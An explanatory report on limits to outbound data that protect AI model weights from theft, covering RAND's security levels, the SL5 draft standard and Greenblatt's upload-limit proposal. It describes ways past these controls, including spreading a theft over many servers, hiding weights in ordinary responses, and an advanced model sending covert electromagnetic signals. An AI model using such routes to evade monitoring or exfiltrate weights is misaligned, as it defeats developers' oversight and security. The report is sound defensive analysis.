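# Egress Bandwidth Controls in AI Developers' Security Commitments and Security Levels

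## What is an egress bandwidth control, and why apply one to model weights?

An egress bandwidth control is a security measure that limits how much data can leave a protected group of computers, or how fast. "Egress" means outbound data. AI developers and security researchers have taken up these limits to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. The weights of a leading model can fill a terabyte (TB, a trillion bytes) or more, and anyone stealing them over a network has to send most of that data through an outbound connection. In May 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described its own controls as restricting the flow of data out of the secure environments where its weights are stored.

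Weights get their value from training. A new model's weights are close to random, and training on enormous datasets adjusts them until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, concentrates on weights because they combine everything that is expensive about a model, namely computing power, data and algorithmic work. It cites training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the finished weights avoids that cost. They still need computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They also need the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers and connections, which they might infer from the weights.

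A stolen copy also escapes most of the developer's safeguards, because many of them run outside the model. Anthropic, for instance, uses classifiers that check prompts and responses and block a narrow class of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These classifiers run on systems that Anthropic controls, so a copy on someone else's hardware runs without them. The copy keeps the refusals trained into the model, but whoever holds the weights can remove those refusals with further training. The developer also cannot recall the file. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

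### The size argument

The size of a weights file is the number of weights (also called parameters) multiplied by the storage each one takes. Large 4, from the French developer Mistral, has 1 trillion parameters, as Stanciuc reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). At one byte each, that is 1 TB. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's model card for its V4 models lists 1.6 trillion parameters for the Pro version and 285 billion for Flash, or 1.6 TB and 285 GB at one byte each. Anyone can download these models, so their weights don't need guarding, but they are a checkable guide to the scale of closed models.

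Each answer a model sends out in normal use is tiny compared with its weights. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical answer from Anthropic's Claude Opus to a competition mathematics problem at about 18,000 bits, or a little over 2 kilobytes. A terabyte would hold about 440 million such answers. Prompts are often longer than answers, but they travel inward and don't count toward an outbound limit. A large developer sends out a great many answers, however, and the main practical doubt about egress limits is whether that total fits under a useful limit.

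Suppose a thief has gained access to a 1 TB file and can copy it out over a link of 10 gigabits per second. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the copy takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. If a control lets only 1 GB leave per day, the same copy takes 1,000 days. That limit averages about 93 kilobits per second, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the link's capacity.

The difference matters because defenders can act while a theft is under way. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) sorts exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of a protected system, by how long it takes. A very fast theft ends before a person can intervene. One that lasts days or weeks gives an incident-response team time to notice and perhaps stop it. If it lasts months or years, the model may no longer be worth having by the time the thief obtains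 it. A limit that stretches a theft from 13 minutes to ten days is therefore useful only if someone is monitoring for it, but a limit that stretches it to three years does some good even without monitoring.

The same limit would do little to protect most other secrets. An allowance of 1 GB a day would still let out tens of thousands of ordinary emails, or several copies of the Linux kernel's compressed source code. Even within an AI company, the argument for a limit applies only to the weights. RAND noted that a model's architecture is far less information, and can leave over a network or in an engineer's head. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) makes the same point about the techniques and design know-how behind AI systems, some of which can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

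A thief does not need all the data in the developer's copy of the weights. RAND pointed out that versions of a model with only 4 bits per weight still perform decently, so a thief could leave out the rest of each number. Many models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the weights are used for any given token (DeepSeek's V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion). RAND thought that even a portion of such a model, perhaps a quarter, might provide dangerous capabilities. Planning should therefore use the effective weight size, which is the smallest amount of data that would still give a thief a useful model. RAND advised assuming that this is at most a tenth of the model's size in memory.

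| Outbound limit | Time to copy 1 TB | Time to copy 100 GB (effective size at a tenth) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 100 GB a day | 10 days | 1 day |
| 1 GB a day | 1,000 days | 100 days |

If much smaller models gained capabilities that were dangerous to spread, RAND added, limiting the rate might cease to be a tenable approach.

### How limits differ

An operator can limit the rate of traffic at each moment or the total over a day, a month or a year. An operator who limits only the rate must set the limit high enough for peak customer demand, and a thief can then use the spare capacity at quieter times. A ceiling of 10 megabytes per second is less than 1% of the capacity of a 10-gigabit-per-second link, but it still lets out 1 TB in 28 hours. A daily total restricts how much a thief can take this way. RAND's examples for researchers who work with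 weights include both kinds of limit, an hourly ceiling on a server's output and a monthly allowance per person. Either kind has to count traffic across all connections together. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues describe an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a 1 TB model that is 100 megabytes per server, which could easily fall within a limit set for each server separately.

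A second difference is whether the limit depends on detecting an attack. A hard cap is a limit that traffic cannot exceed under any circumstances. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the non-profit SL5 Task Force, calls for a hard cap in hardware on outbound flow from the zone holding the weights, so that the limit holds even when attackers get past other defences or detection fails. A detect-and-block control monitors traffic for unusual outbound volume and cuts it off. The controls Anthropic described in 2025 are mostly of this kind. Its systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use points to a possible theft. The company also expected its rate limits to become low enough, over time, that stealing the weights before detection would be very difficult even for an attacker deep inside its systems. That would combine the two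 approaches, because a low limit would give detection more time to work.

An attacker can beat a detect-and-block control by staying under the alarm threshold or by getting the whole file out before the block takes effect. A hard cap avoids both problems, but it restricts legitimate traffic even when there is no attack, and it protects nothing if the operator sets it too high.

A bandwidth limit restricts how much data leaves, while deny-by-default egress restricts where it goes by blocking outbound connections unless the destination is on an approved list. Deny-by-default egress can stop malicious software from sending files to an unknown server. It is much weaker against a thief who uses an approved route, and a model that serves customers always has one. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (one of whom works at Anthropic) study this attack, in which someone who controls a server hides pieces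 of the weights inside ordinary-looking responses, a technique known as steganography. Because the destination is legitimate, a defender can act only on the volume or content of the responses. NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls and the starting point for the SL5 draft, also treats the two controls separately. Its list of ways to prevent exfiltration has one entry for disconnecting unneeded external interfaces and another for detecting departures from the expected volume of traffic.

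What the limit covers depends on where the boundary lies. RAND calls the isolated equipment that holds a copy of the weights a "protected setup", which can be a single device or a whole data center. If it is a data center, the limit applies to traffic between the data center and everything outside it, including the company's own offices. Thiergart and colleagues set a tighter boundary around what they call a Weight Enclave, an isolated zone within one facility, which itself sits inside a larger network with no outside connections. Training and other work that needs direct access to the weights happens inside the enclave.

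A wide boundary makes a low limit more practical because high-volume traffic between machines stays inside it. But it also puts more machines and people inside, where the limit does not apply. Wherever the boundary is drawn, the limit does not protect a forgotten copy of the weights outside it.

### Greenblatt's case for upload limits

In February 2024, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt developed the idea at length in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He focused on inference servers, the machines that run a finished model to answer queries. A developer cannot take these servers offline because customers need the answers. Greenblatt proposed capping the total amount of data they could upload at a level that would let the answers out but not the weights.

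An attacker who controls every machine holding a secret can normally take the secret. Greenblatt thought weights might be an exception because the limit could be enforced outside those machines, on the cable that carries data out of the building. Counting bits is simple enough for basic devices with no internet connection and perhaps just a display for staff to read. Physical splitters on the optical fibre would feed several independent counters, some made with a different manufacturing process so that one hidden hardware flaw could not disable them all. The cable itself would be incapable of fast uploads, so copying the weights would take a long time even if all the monitoring failed. Taking over the inference servers gives an attacker no control over any of this equipment. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues make the same point with the example of a GPU, the type of chip that runs the model,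 connected to a single wire that lets out 100 GB a day. An adversary with full control of the chip still could not extract data any faster.

Data can also leak through side channels such as the timing of messages, and Greenblatt allowed that keeping these leaks negligible might require the computers that operate the cable to stay uncompromised. The argument therefore covers "fully compromised" servers behind the cable, but not compromised equipment on it. The building also needs protection, and he sketched a data center with thick concrete walls, a single entrance, shielding against radio signals and searches of everyone who leaves. Thieves could still try to drill through a wall or smuggle out a storage device, but he considered forcing them into physical methods a big win.

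He also saw some value in a limit too loose to prevent the theft. If it allowed total uploads of, say, several times the size of the weights, an attacker would still have to take over a large share of the outbound traffic for a long time. The attacker would need to fake a lot of customer activity or hide data in real answers, and users might notice the drop in quality.

Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that the scheme could, fairly cheaply, prevent anyone from extracting the weights without getting past the data center's physical security. He gave about a 60% chance that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence, even without strong guarantees. His post is best read as a well-argued design sketch, and these estimates as guesses. He wrote that he was not a security expert and had spent some 30 to 50 hours thinking about the subject. No specialist had reviewed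 the post, and he did not claim that the basic idea was new.

Greenblatt himself listed several gaps. An attacker who cannot remove the weights might still run the model unmonitored inside the hacked data center. He judged this considerably less bad than losing the weights, but still dangerous. An attacker could also compress the weights first, or use the data center's own chips to train a smaller imitation of the model and steal that. He thought the imitation would be hard to hide, because training it would tie up many GPUs for a while.

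### Security levels and company policies

Outbound limits have entered public discussion through two kinds of document. The first kind, written by people outside the AI companies, defines graded levels of security. RAND's 2024 report has five, each defined by the attackers it should stop: amateurs at SL1, opportunistic professionals at SL2, criminal syndicates and insiders at SL3, the standard operations of leading state-level hackers at SL4, and their top-priority operations at SL5. The SL5 Task Force's draft sets out detailed requirements for SL5. Companies don't have to follow either document, and RAND stressed that its benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

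The other kind is a voluntary policy in which a developer ties its safeguards to what its models can do. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the ASL-3 Security Standard for a model that reaches a certain capability threshold. Anthropic itself assesses whether the weights are "highly protected" against theft by non-state attackers. RAND observed in 2024 that such policies had not yet defined concrete plans for security measures, and it offered developers its security levels as a rough blueprint.

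## What outbound limits do RAND's security levels set?

RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by a team of six led by Sella Nevo, in May 2024. The report aims to describe what it would take to protect a leading model's weights from theft by anyone from hobbyist hackers to the most capable governments. It suggests caps on outbound data at the three highest of its five security levels. The caps cover different things, and some of the figures are inconsistent.

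RAND relied mainly on interviews with 32 experts (31 according to the report's concluding chapter). Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government information security staff, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts with experience at leading developers, and two insider threat specialists. RAND thanks Jason Clinton by name as one of the experts. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* identified him in 2023 as Anthropic's chief information security officer. Clinton said he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect the one file that held Claude's weights. RAND cautions that the experts it consulted do not all support everything in the report.

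An interim version came out in October 2023, according to Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence*. It is unclear whether it already proposed output limits. VentureBeat covered that version's list of about 40 ways to steal weights and mentioned no such limits. Fierce Network also said the US Department of Defense commissioned the final report, but RAND says gifts from its supporters funded it.

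The 2024 recommendations assume that the weights of frontier models will keep growing and that customers will need constant online access to the models.

### Attackers and levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines each by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each security level is the protection needed against the class with the same number and includes all the controls of the levels below it.

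| Attacker class | Scale of one operation | Level | Limit on outbound volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | None |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | None |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access | SL3 | Optional cap on researchers' output, for example 1% of the weights' size a year |
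| OC4: standard operations by leading state-level hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | SL4 | Hardware cap on all continuous connections, for example 5% a year |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | SL5 | 50 GB a month from an isolated network |

To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND listed 38 attack methods and asked experts to rate how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each one, from 1 (up to a 20% chance) to 5 (more than 80%). A defence against a given method went into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. RAND then revised the lists over several rounds of expert comment. The output limits therefore come from expert judgement, and neither step tested a limit on a working system.

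SL1 and SL2 don't cap outbound volume, but SL2 includes measures that prepare for a cap. Under SL2, the developer keeps weights only on servers, not laptops, and either prevents stray copies or searches the network for them. RAND calls this centralisation a prerequisite for many other controls.

RAND describes each benchmark as the estimated minimum for a system that meets the level's goals, but repeatedly says that the benchmarks are not a standard. They are for calibration and give a rough sense of how much protection a set of measures is likely to provide. They should inform a security team's decisions, not replace them, and a team may reach the same protection with somewhat different measures.

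### SL3: a cap as one option among three

SL3 is the first level that has to stop the developer's own staff from copying the weights. An employee who can open the weights file can copy it, so RAND says nobody should have direct read access, not even authorised users. They instead work with the weights through an interface that makes copying difficult, for which RAND recommends three designs.

A developer's security team can approve a small set of functions and block all other access to the weights. For customers, the interface accepts text and returns only the model's output. Trusted researchers who fine-tune a model get two more functions, one that runs data forward through the model and one that passes corrections back. The team has to check these functions carefully, because even a function that returns a single weight on request can leak all of them if an engineer calls it enough times.

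A developer can instead restrict how much comes out. Researchers can run any code on the weights inside a secure environment that limits total output to, for example, less than 1% of the weights' size per year, which is less than 10 GB for a 1 TB model. RAND gives the example of a server with two connections, one that only takes in code and data and another that returns results at no more than 400 KB an hour. It adds that approved researchers could each receive a monthly quota of 1 GB, with a hard limit on the number of accounts with a quota, such as 50.

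In the other design, engineers work freely on an isolated computer or network with its external connections disabled, and security staff make sure that no storage device enters or leaves the room. The design doesn't cap output inside the room, because people can take very little out in their heads or on paper. RAND thought this design was promising for the most flexible work, but expensive and hard to scale.

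At SL3, every interface to every copy of the weights must use at least one approved design, and the security team may add its own. A developer can therefore meet SL3 without capping outbound volume anywhere, which matters when comparing SL3 with Anthropic's ASL-3 controls.

The main argument for the capped server is that it lets researchers keep working. Much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their internals needs full access to the weights, and RAND acknowledged that many existing workflows fit none of its three designs. With a cap, researchers can run arbitrary code but can't copy the weights out. RAND therefore allows 100 people to have output-limited access, compared with 50 for direct access on an isolated network and 20 for making copies. Some experts insisted that access be cut to the low tens of people, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. RAND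 suggested that tighter interfaces could ease the conflict.

SL3 sets no total cap on customer traffic and uses a detect-and-block control instead. The developer limits how fast any one set of credentials can query the model and watches for anomalies such as jumps in throughput or large amounts of output that isn't readable text. It adds up activity across all users to catch an attacker who spreads a theft over many fake accounts.

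RAND estimates that with a limit of 100 tokens per second, stealing all the weights would probably take months. That estimate is very cautious for a single account. If the model chooses each token from 100,000 possibilities, a token carries at most about 17 bits, so 100 tokens per second comes to roughly 6.5 GB a year. One account would need about 150 years to send out 1 TB. A thousand accounts would need about eight weeks, so monitoring across users matters more than the limit on each account.

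SL3 also has to allow full copies of the weights, because a developer that opens a new data center needs to send them there and any useful cap would block the transfer. RAND's separate procedure for these transfers requires several people, including a senior figure such as the chief information security officer, to approve each one and fix the number of copies in advance. The developer also monitors and records the copying. An attacker who can forge the approvals could use this procedure to get around the cap.

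### SL4: a hardware cap on every connection

At SL4 the cap is no longer optional. The developer keeps weights only in protected setups, and hardware, such as RAND's example of a cable with limited bandwidth, limits all continuous output from a setup to the outside world. RAND notes that this cap applies to every interface to the weights, including the connections that carry answers to customers, while the SL3 cap applies to only some.

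Total outbound data across all connections must not exceed some fraction of the weights' size per year, for example 5%. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year, or an average of about 12.7 kilobits per second, which is slower than a typical mid-1990s dial-up modem. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits would work and how they would affect legitimate use.

RAND moves from software to hardware controls because it expects state-level hackers to have many "zero-days", software flaws that the vendor doesn't yet know about. It advises developers to stop trusting software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. All traffic in and out of a protected setup should instead go through simple, specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary code and supports only requests for answers or, where necessary, training.

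Several other SL4 measures close routes around the cap. Staff remove cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi parts from the machines, block USB ports with epoxy, and keep phones and laptops away from the area. The machines cannot share a room with untrusted devices or be visible through a window. RAND suspected that a standard cloud service couldn't meet these conditions, though a more specialised one might.

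RAND calls for four independent security layers at SL4, up from two at SL3, and an output cap can be at most one of the four. RAND defines an independent layer as one that should hold even if all the others fail.

SL4 also includes two kinds of exfiltration test. In the automated test, the developer places software inside the protected setup that continually tries to replicate itself and contact an internet address. In the manual test, a team starts from the server that holds the weights and looks for creative ways to get information out, and the developer then closes the routes they find. These tests look for unguarded routes out, but they would not by themselves show whether a cap is low enough, since a properly metered connection can still carry too much data.

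RAND leaves open whether the 5% cap applies to each protected setup or to all of a developer's setups combined. The text most naturally reads as a cap on each setup, and a developer may have many, each with its own copy of the weights. Twenty setups with 5% each could together let out the equivalent of the whole model in a year. An attacker would have to compromise all twenty and take a different piece from each, which is much harder than breaking into one, but the same kind of distributed theft defeats separate limits on individual servers.

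### SL5: isolated networks and sealed modules

RAND offers two ways to store weights at SL5 and expects a developer to use both. Training, and any research that needs direct access to the weights, would take place on a completely isolated network. Models that serve users would run inside sealed hardware modules.

Data leaves the isolated network rarely, and only after a strict review by several people. It leaves encrypted, on devices that are easy to destroy and that hold at most a hundredth of the full weights. RAND suggests optical discs, each holding no more than 10 GB for a 1 TB model. No more than 50 GB a month may leave by all routes combined. This total includes removable media as well as network traffic, so it is broader than the SL4 cap, which applies to continuous connections.

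The one exception is that the weights can leave the isolated network inside a special version of a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that companies already use to guard encryption keys. RAND's version would hold the whole model and could only answer queries and perform fine-tuning. It would have no function for outputting the weights. Fine-tuning can leak information about them, so the hardware would also restrict it enough that all the requests expected over the device's life could not reveal the weights.

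RAND sets no separate volume limit for these modules, but they must sit inside an SL4-style protected setup, so the SL4 cap still applies to whatever they send out. RAND considered this approach far more robust than its other proposals, but it knew of no existing implementation and left some questions open, such as how the modules would exchange data with one another during training.

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve, but it has since become more optimistic about at least one use. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presents a design for SL5 facilities that run trained models, and argues that developers can build them now with proven technology. The design uses data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. The paper recommends such facilities for national security work,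 emergency response and pilot projects.

### How much must a thief take?

Each of these limits is only as reliable as the estimate of how much data a thief needs. RAND's effective weight size is smaller than the full size because a thief could take a 4-bit or partial copy, and RAND expects people to find further ways to reduce the data needed.

The reductions from compressing the weights and from stealing only part of them multiply. If the developer stores each weight in 16 bits, a copy at 4 bits per weight is a quarter of the size. If a quarter of that copy is enough to provide dangerous capabilities, the thief needs only a sixteenth of the original, or about 63 GB of a 1 TB file. For a 1 TB file already stored at 8 bits per weight, the thief needs 125 GB, and for one stored at 4 bits, 250 GB. RAND's advice to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the file, and preferably less, is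 therefore about right for the first two cases and cautious for the third. Most of the uncertainty in these figures comes from RAND's guess that a quarter of a model might be enough.

RAND also doubted that a thief could make real use of a very small share of the weights, such as 1%, which is why a cap above zero is acceptable. RAND warned that the field was young and that this assessment might change.

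RAND worried about much smaller models becoming dangerous, and the figures for a 30 GB model show why. A fixed allowance of 50 GB a month would let the whole file out in under three weeks. With a cap of 5% of the model's size a year, the theft would still take 20 years, but only because all output would be restricted to 1.5 GB a year, or about 380 bits per second. As models shrink, a fixed allowance protects them less and a percentage cap leaves less room for legitimate work.

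The model files needed for a given level of performance may get smaller. In its 2026 report on algorithmic insights, RAND notes that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023. A developer who needs less computing power can often use a smaller model, which takes up less storage. Frontier models, however, are getting larger.

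### Where the figures do not fit together

The table applies each of RAND's figures to a 1 TB model with an effective size of 100 GB. It assumes that a thief uses the entire allowance.

| Limit | Output per year | Share of 1 TB | Time to take 1 TB | Time to take 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: 1% a year | 10 GB | 1% | 100 years | 10 years |
| SL3: 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 0.35% | 285 years | 29 years |
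| SL3: one quota of 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 1.2% | 83 years | 8 years |
| SL3: 50 such quotas | 600 GB | 60% | 20 months | 2 months |
| SL4: 5% a year | 50 GB | 5% | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5: 50 GB a month | 600 GB | 60% | 20 months | 2 months |

RAND says that its limit of 400 KB an hour lets researchers read no more than about 100 bits per second. The correct figure is about 890 bits, or 111 bytes, per second, so "bits" is probably a mistake for "bytes".

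The SL3 quotas are a more serious problem. A researcher who uses 1 GB every month takes out 1.2% of a 1 TB model in a year, which exceeds the 1% that RAND suggests for everyone together. Fifty such researchers would take out 60% of the model. The quota also doesn't match the example server, which at 400 KB an hour would need about 104 days to output 1 GB. RAND limits quotas to 50 accounts in one place but allows 100 people output-limited access in another. Perhaps only half of them would get a quota, but if all 100 did, they could take out 1.2 TB a year, more than the whole model.

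The quotas protect much better against a lone insider than against the criminal syndicates that SL3 is also supposed to stop. At 1 GB a month per account, one dishonest employee would need eight years to take even the reduced copy. A criminal group that had taken over all 50 accounts would need two months, and under RAND's definition such a group has several months to work with. A shared ceiling across all accounts, like the one in RAND's 1% example, would fix this.

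SL5 should be stricter than SL4, but for a 1 TB model its allowance of 50 GB a month is twelve times SL4's 50 GB a year. The two limits can be partly reconciled because SL5 includes every SL4 control. The 5% cap therefore still applies to any continuous connection, and an isolated network should have no such connections to the outside. On that reading, the 50 GB is an allowance for discs that people carry out by hand after a review.

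Even so, the monthly allowance itself provides little protection. Ten 10 GB discs would hold the reduced copy, and attackers could take them out within the allowance in two months. RAND assumes that SL5 attackers can spend years on an operation. The review, the guards and the rule that nobody works with the system alone would have to stop them. The allowance is also fixed in gigabytes, while the SL4 cap grows with the model, so the two are equal only for a 12 TB model.

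RAND also doesn't say whether the percentages in its examples refer to the full size or the effective size, though it tells developers to use the effective size when they set limits. If SL4's 5% refers to the full 1 TB, a thief could take the reduced copy in two years, only twice as long as the year RAND gives an SL4 attacker. If it refers to the effective 100 GB, the cap falls to 5 GB a year and the theft takes 20 years. Using the effective size would also lower the SL3 ceiling from 10 GB a year to 1 GB, and RAND's example server could send more than three times that amount.

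These figures can't serve as requirements as they stand. RAND presents nearly all of them as examples and says more research is needed to set the SL4 threshold more accurately. Only the SL5 allowance is given without such a qualifier, and it is among the loosest in the table. RAND doesn't explain how it arrived at any of the figures. An auditor who relied on them alone could pass a company whose weights might be stolen in two months and fail one that let out 2% a year under a single well-enforced ceiling.

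RAND's design choices are sounder than its numbers. The optional cap at SL3 covers some interfaces and is enforced in software. At SL4 the cap is mandatory, covers all interfaces and is enforced in hardware, an approach the SL5 Task Force's 2026 draft also takes. A developer could keep that structure and calculate its own limit by dividing the effective size by the time a theft should take. For an effective size of 100 GB and a target of ten years, the limit is 10 GB a year, which has to cover all accounts, connections and protected setups combined.

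## Do later standards and laws require outbound limits?

One standard published since RAND's 2024 report, the SL5 Task Force's draft of March 2026, calls for a fixed limit on outbound data. The draft is voluntary and lets each developer choose the size of the limit. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives output rate limiting as an example of a safeguard, but the state laws in California and New York don't mention it.

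### The SL5 draft standard

The SL5 Task Force is a project of a US non-profit. The Institute for Security and Technology considers it likely that AI companies on their present course will start automating AI research before they reach SL5 (*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*). The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Its draft therefore covers only measures that need years of preparation, such as secure buildings, specialised chips, staff vetting and the cap on outbound data. Version 0.1 appears to be the latest, and Thiergart and colleagues expect to refine it significantly.

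The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US catalogue of security controls. Many of these controls have blanks for each organisation to fill in, such as how often to run a test. An overlay keeps the catalogue's wording, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance for a particular use. Organisations that already work with the NIST catalogue can see what SL5 adds.

The outbound cap comes under control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration". NIST's text requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration and to test for it at intervals the organisation chooses. NIST's commentary suggests techniques such as watching for unusual traffic volumes, but it doesn't mention a fixed cap. Thiergart and colleagues add one, enforced in hardware at the boundary of each Weight Enclave (the isolated zone that holds the weights). Developers must also monitor traffic and look for hidden data, but the cap has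 to work even when those measures fail.

The draft doesn't give a figure for the cap. Developers are to set it based on the model's size and the attackers they expect, so that a theft would take unacceptably long. An appendix lists the thresholds as an open question. The draft also doesn't fill in NIST's blank for how often to test for exfiltration. Two developers could therefore choose very different caps for the same model and both claim to comply. RAND's 2024 report did give a figure for SL5, 50 GB a month, although that figure has its own problems.

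The control also depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs that need to leave the enclave. The draft says developers need alternative controls where this isn't true, but doesn't specify them.

Customer traffic is the most obvious threat to this assumption, and the draft avoids it by excluding customers. Weight Enclaves sit inside a larger "SL5 Network" with no connections to outside networks and no publicly accessible systems, so a model protected this way couldn't answer queries from the public over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind an AI company close to fully automating its own research, which they expect would get more of its models' value from internal research than from selling access.

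Automated researchers also produce a lot of output, including code, experiment plans and long chains of reasoning. Under the draft, they run their experiments outside the enclave, in the wider SL5 Network. The draft suggests reducing outbound volume by removing the model's reasoning from its responses and combining results before they leave. The model inside the enclave could also send out only a high-level plan for less capable models outside to carry out.

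A developer can instead move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, where the cap doesn't affect them, but only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there, and nobody may program interactively. Researchers who study a model's internals would find this restrictive, because they often write small pieces of code, look at the result and try again. RAND's capped server from 2024 was meant to let such researchers run any code they liked, whereas the SL5 draft restricts code as well as outbound data.

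The cap is also only one of two barriers. Someone who slowly sent the weights out of an enclave would still need to get them out of the SL5 Network. That network can span several sites, though, and the encrypted links between them pass through places the developer doesn't control.

A bandwidth cap on a network cable does not stop data from leaving by other means. Thiergart and colleagues note that an advanced model might be able to send a covert signal by varying the electromagnetic emissions of its own hardware. They require shielded racks for systems in the enclaves that process protected models and ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones throughout the secure area.

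### The cost to training across several sites

The cap also obstructs some legitimate work. Each Weight Enclave must be in a single facility, and enclaves in different facilities may not connect directly over a network. Any transfer too large for the cap must travel on encrypted physical media, such as drives that staff carry between sites. Thiergart and colleagues say that training across several sites may be infeasible under this rule or require methods very different from today's.

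Sites training one model together have to keep exchanging updates to its weights, and these updates can be as large as the weights. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, an uncompressed update at 2 bytes per parameter is 2 TB. Under a cap of 1 GB a day, sending one update would take 2,000 days, so the sites would have to compress each update about 2,000-fold to exchange them daily. A cap low enough to stop the weights from leaving will generally stop full updates as well, because the hardware can't distinguish updates from weights.

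The draft describes one speculative way around this for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and receives a score. Staff would carry the updates between sites on physical media once a day. It is unknown whether a leading model could be trained competitively this way.

This burden could be large, because developers have strong reasons to use several sites. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft paper from the US standards agency NIST, explains that using several sites gets around the limits on power, cooling and space at any one data center. It cites Microsoft, which links distant data centers with dedicated optical fibre so they can train a model together in near real time. A developer that had built its training around such links would have to redesign it to meet the SL5 draft.

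Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against the most capable states, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers in series, and they invite evidence that might change the requirement. If such links can't be secured, carrying media by hand may be the only safe option for large transfers.

RAND's monthly allowance for SL5 counted removable media, but the SL5 draft sets no limit on how much data they may carry, which brings back a risk that the cap was supposed to remove. The draft instead protects those transfers with encryption, physical safeguards and a rule that two people must authorise operations on the weights, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. It also suggests that private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough to stop a state's agents, and that governments may have to help. The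 security of the largest transfers would therefore depend heavily on staff vetting, one of the less certain parts of the standard.

### Who contributed to the draft

The acknowledgments name 19 people, four of whom work at Anthropic. One of the four is Jason Clinton, now listed as the company's deputy chief information security officer. The acknowledgments also include Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer; Vijay Bolina, who formerly held that post at Google DeepMind; and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA).

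Thiergart and colleagues state that the people on this list contributed but don't necessarily endorse everything in the document, and that the list is unfinished. It shows that senior security staff at two leading developers have taken part in discussions about the standard, but not that either company has accepted the cap or installed one.

### RAND's reports of 2026

RAND's design for secure inference data centers, published in August 2026, aims for the same level of protection in a different way. Because these facilities only need to run finished models, not support training or experiments, their designers can reduce critical hardware to a few necessary functions. They can then use formal methods to prove mathematically that a component behaves as specified. The design divides each facility into strictly separate parts and uses formally verified protocols and one-way data diodes to control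 what passes between them.

A diode controls the direction of traffic but not its volume. A facility that answers queries needs at least one outbound path, and a thief who got the weights onto that path could send them out through the diode. The separation between the parts is supposed to prevent this. RAND's summary of the design doesn't mention a cap on volume.

A hardware cap restricts what attackers can do even if they already control the machines next to the weights. Partitioning and verification are meant to prevent them from gaining that control. A developer could use both, so that the cap would limit the damage if the proofs had gaps. The operating constraints on RAND's design limit its general use. The SL5 draft gives up public access but is meant to allow training and research.

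RAND's other report, published in July 2026, deals with algorithmic insights, the know-how behind AI systems. An outbound cap gives them little protection because some fit in a few lines of code. The tightest limit among RAND's 2024 examples for a 1 TB model, 400 KB an hour, would let out 4 KB of code, roughly a printed page or two, in 36 seconds. A cap low enough to prevent that would also block nearly all useful work.

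RAND lists 44 ways to steal insights. The people it consulted considered human intelligence and other routes outside computer networks highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to states. For example, an employee might give something away in a conference talk. RAND mainly recommends compartmentalisation, limiting how many people and systems hold a complete insight. At the higher levels, this requires isolated facilities and restrictions on travel and communication.

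RAND grades the protection of insights separately from that of weights, because a developer may reasonably want stronger protection for one than the other. Its example is a company that aims for SL4 for its weights but only the second level for its insights. Someone who has the weights can still work out some of the techniques behind them, so RAND treats adequate protection of the weights as a precondition for protecting insights. An outbound cap helps meet that precondition.

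The SL5 draft has the same gap. Thiergart and colleagues count AI research and software among the assets that need protection, but much of this material would be in the wider SL5 Network, outside the enclaves and their caps. Its protection there depends on the network's isolation, the secure buildings and the vetting of staff.

### What the laws require

None of the three main legal texts on advanced AI sets a maximum outbound rate or volume.

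| Text | Status in December 2026 | Developers covered | Outbound limits |
|---|---|---|---|
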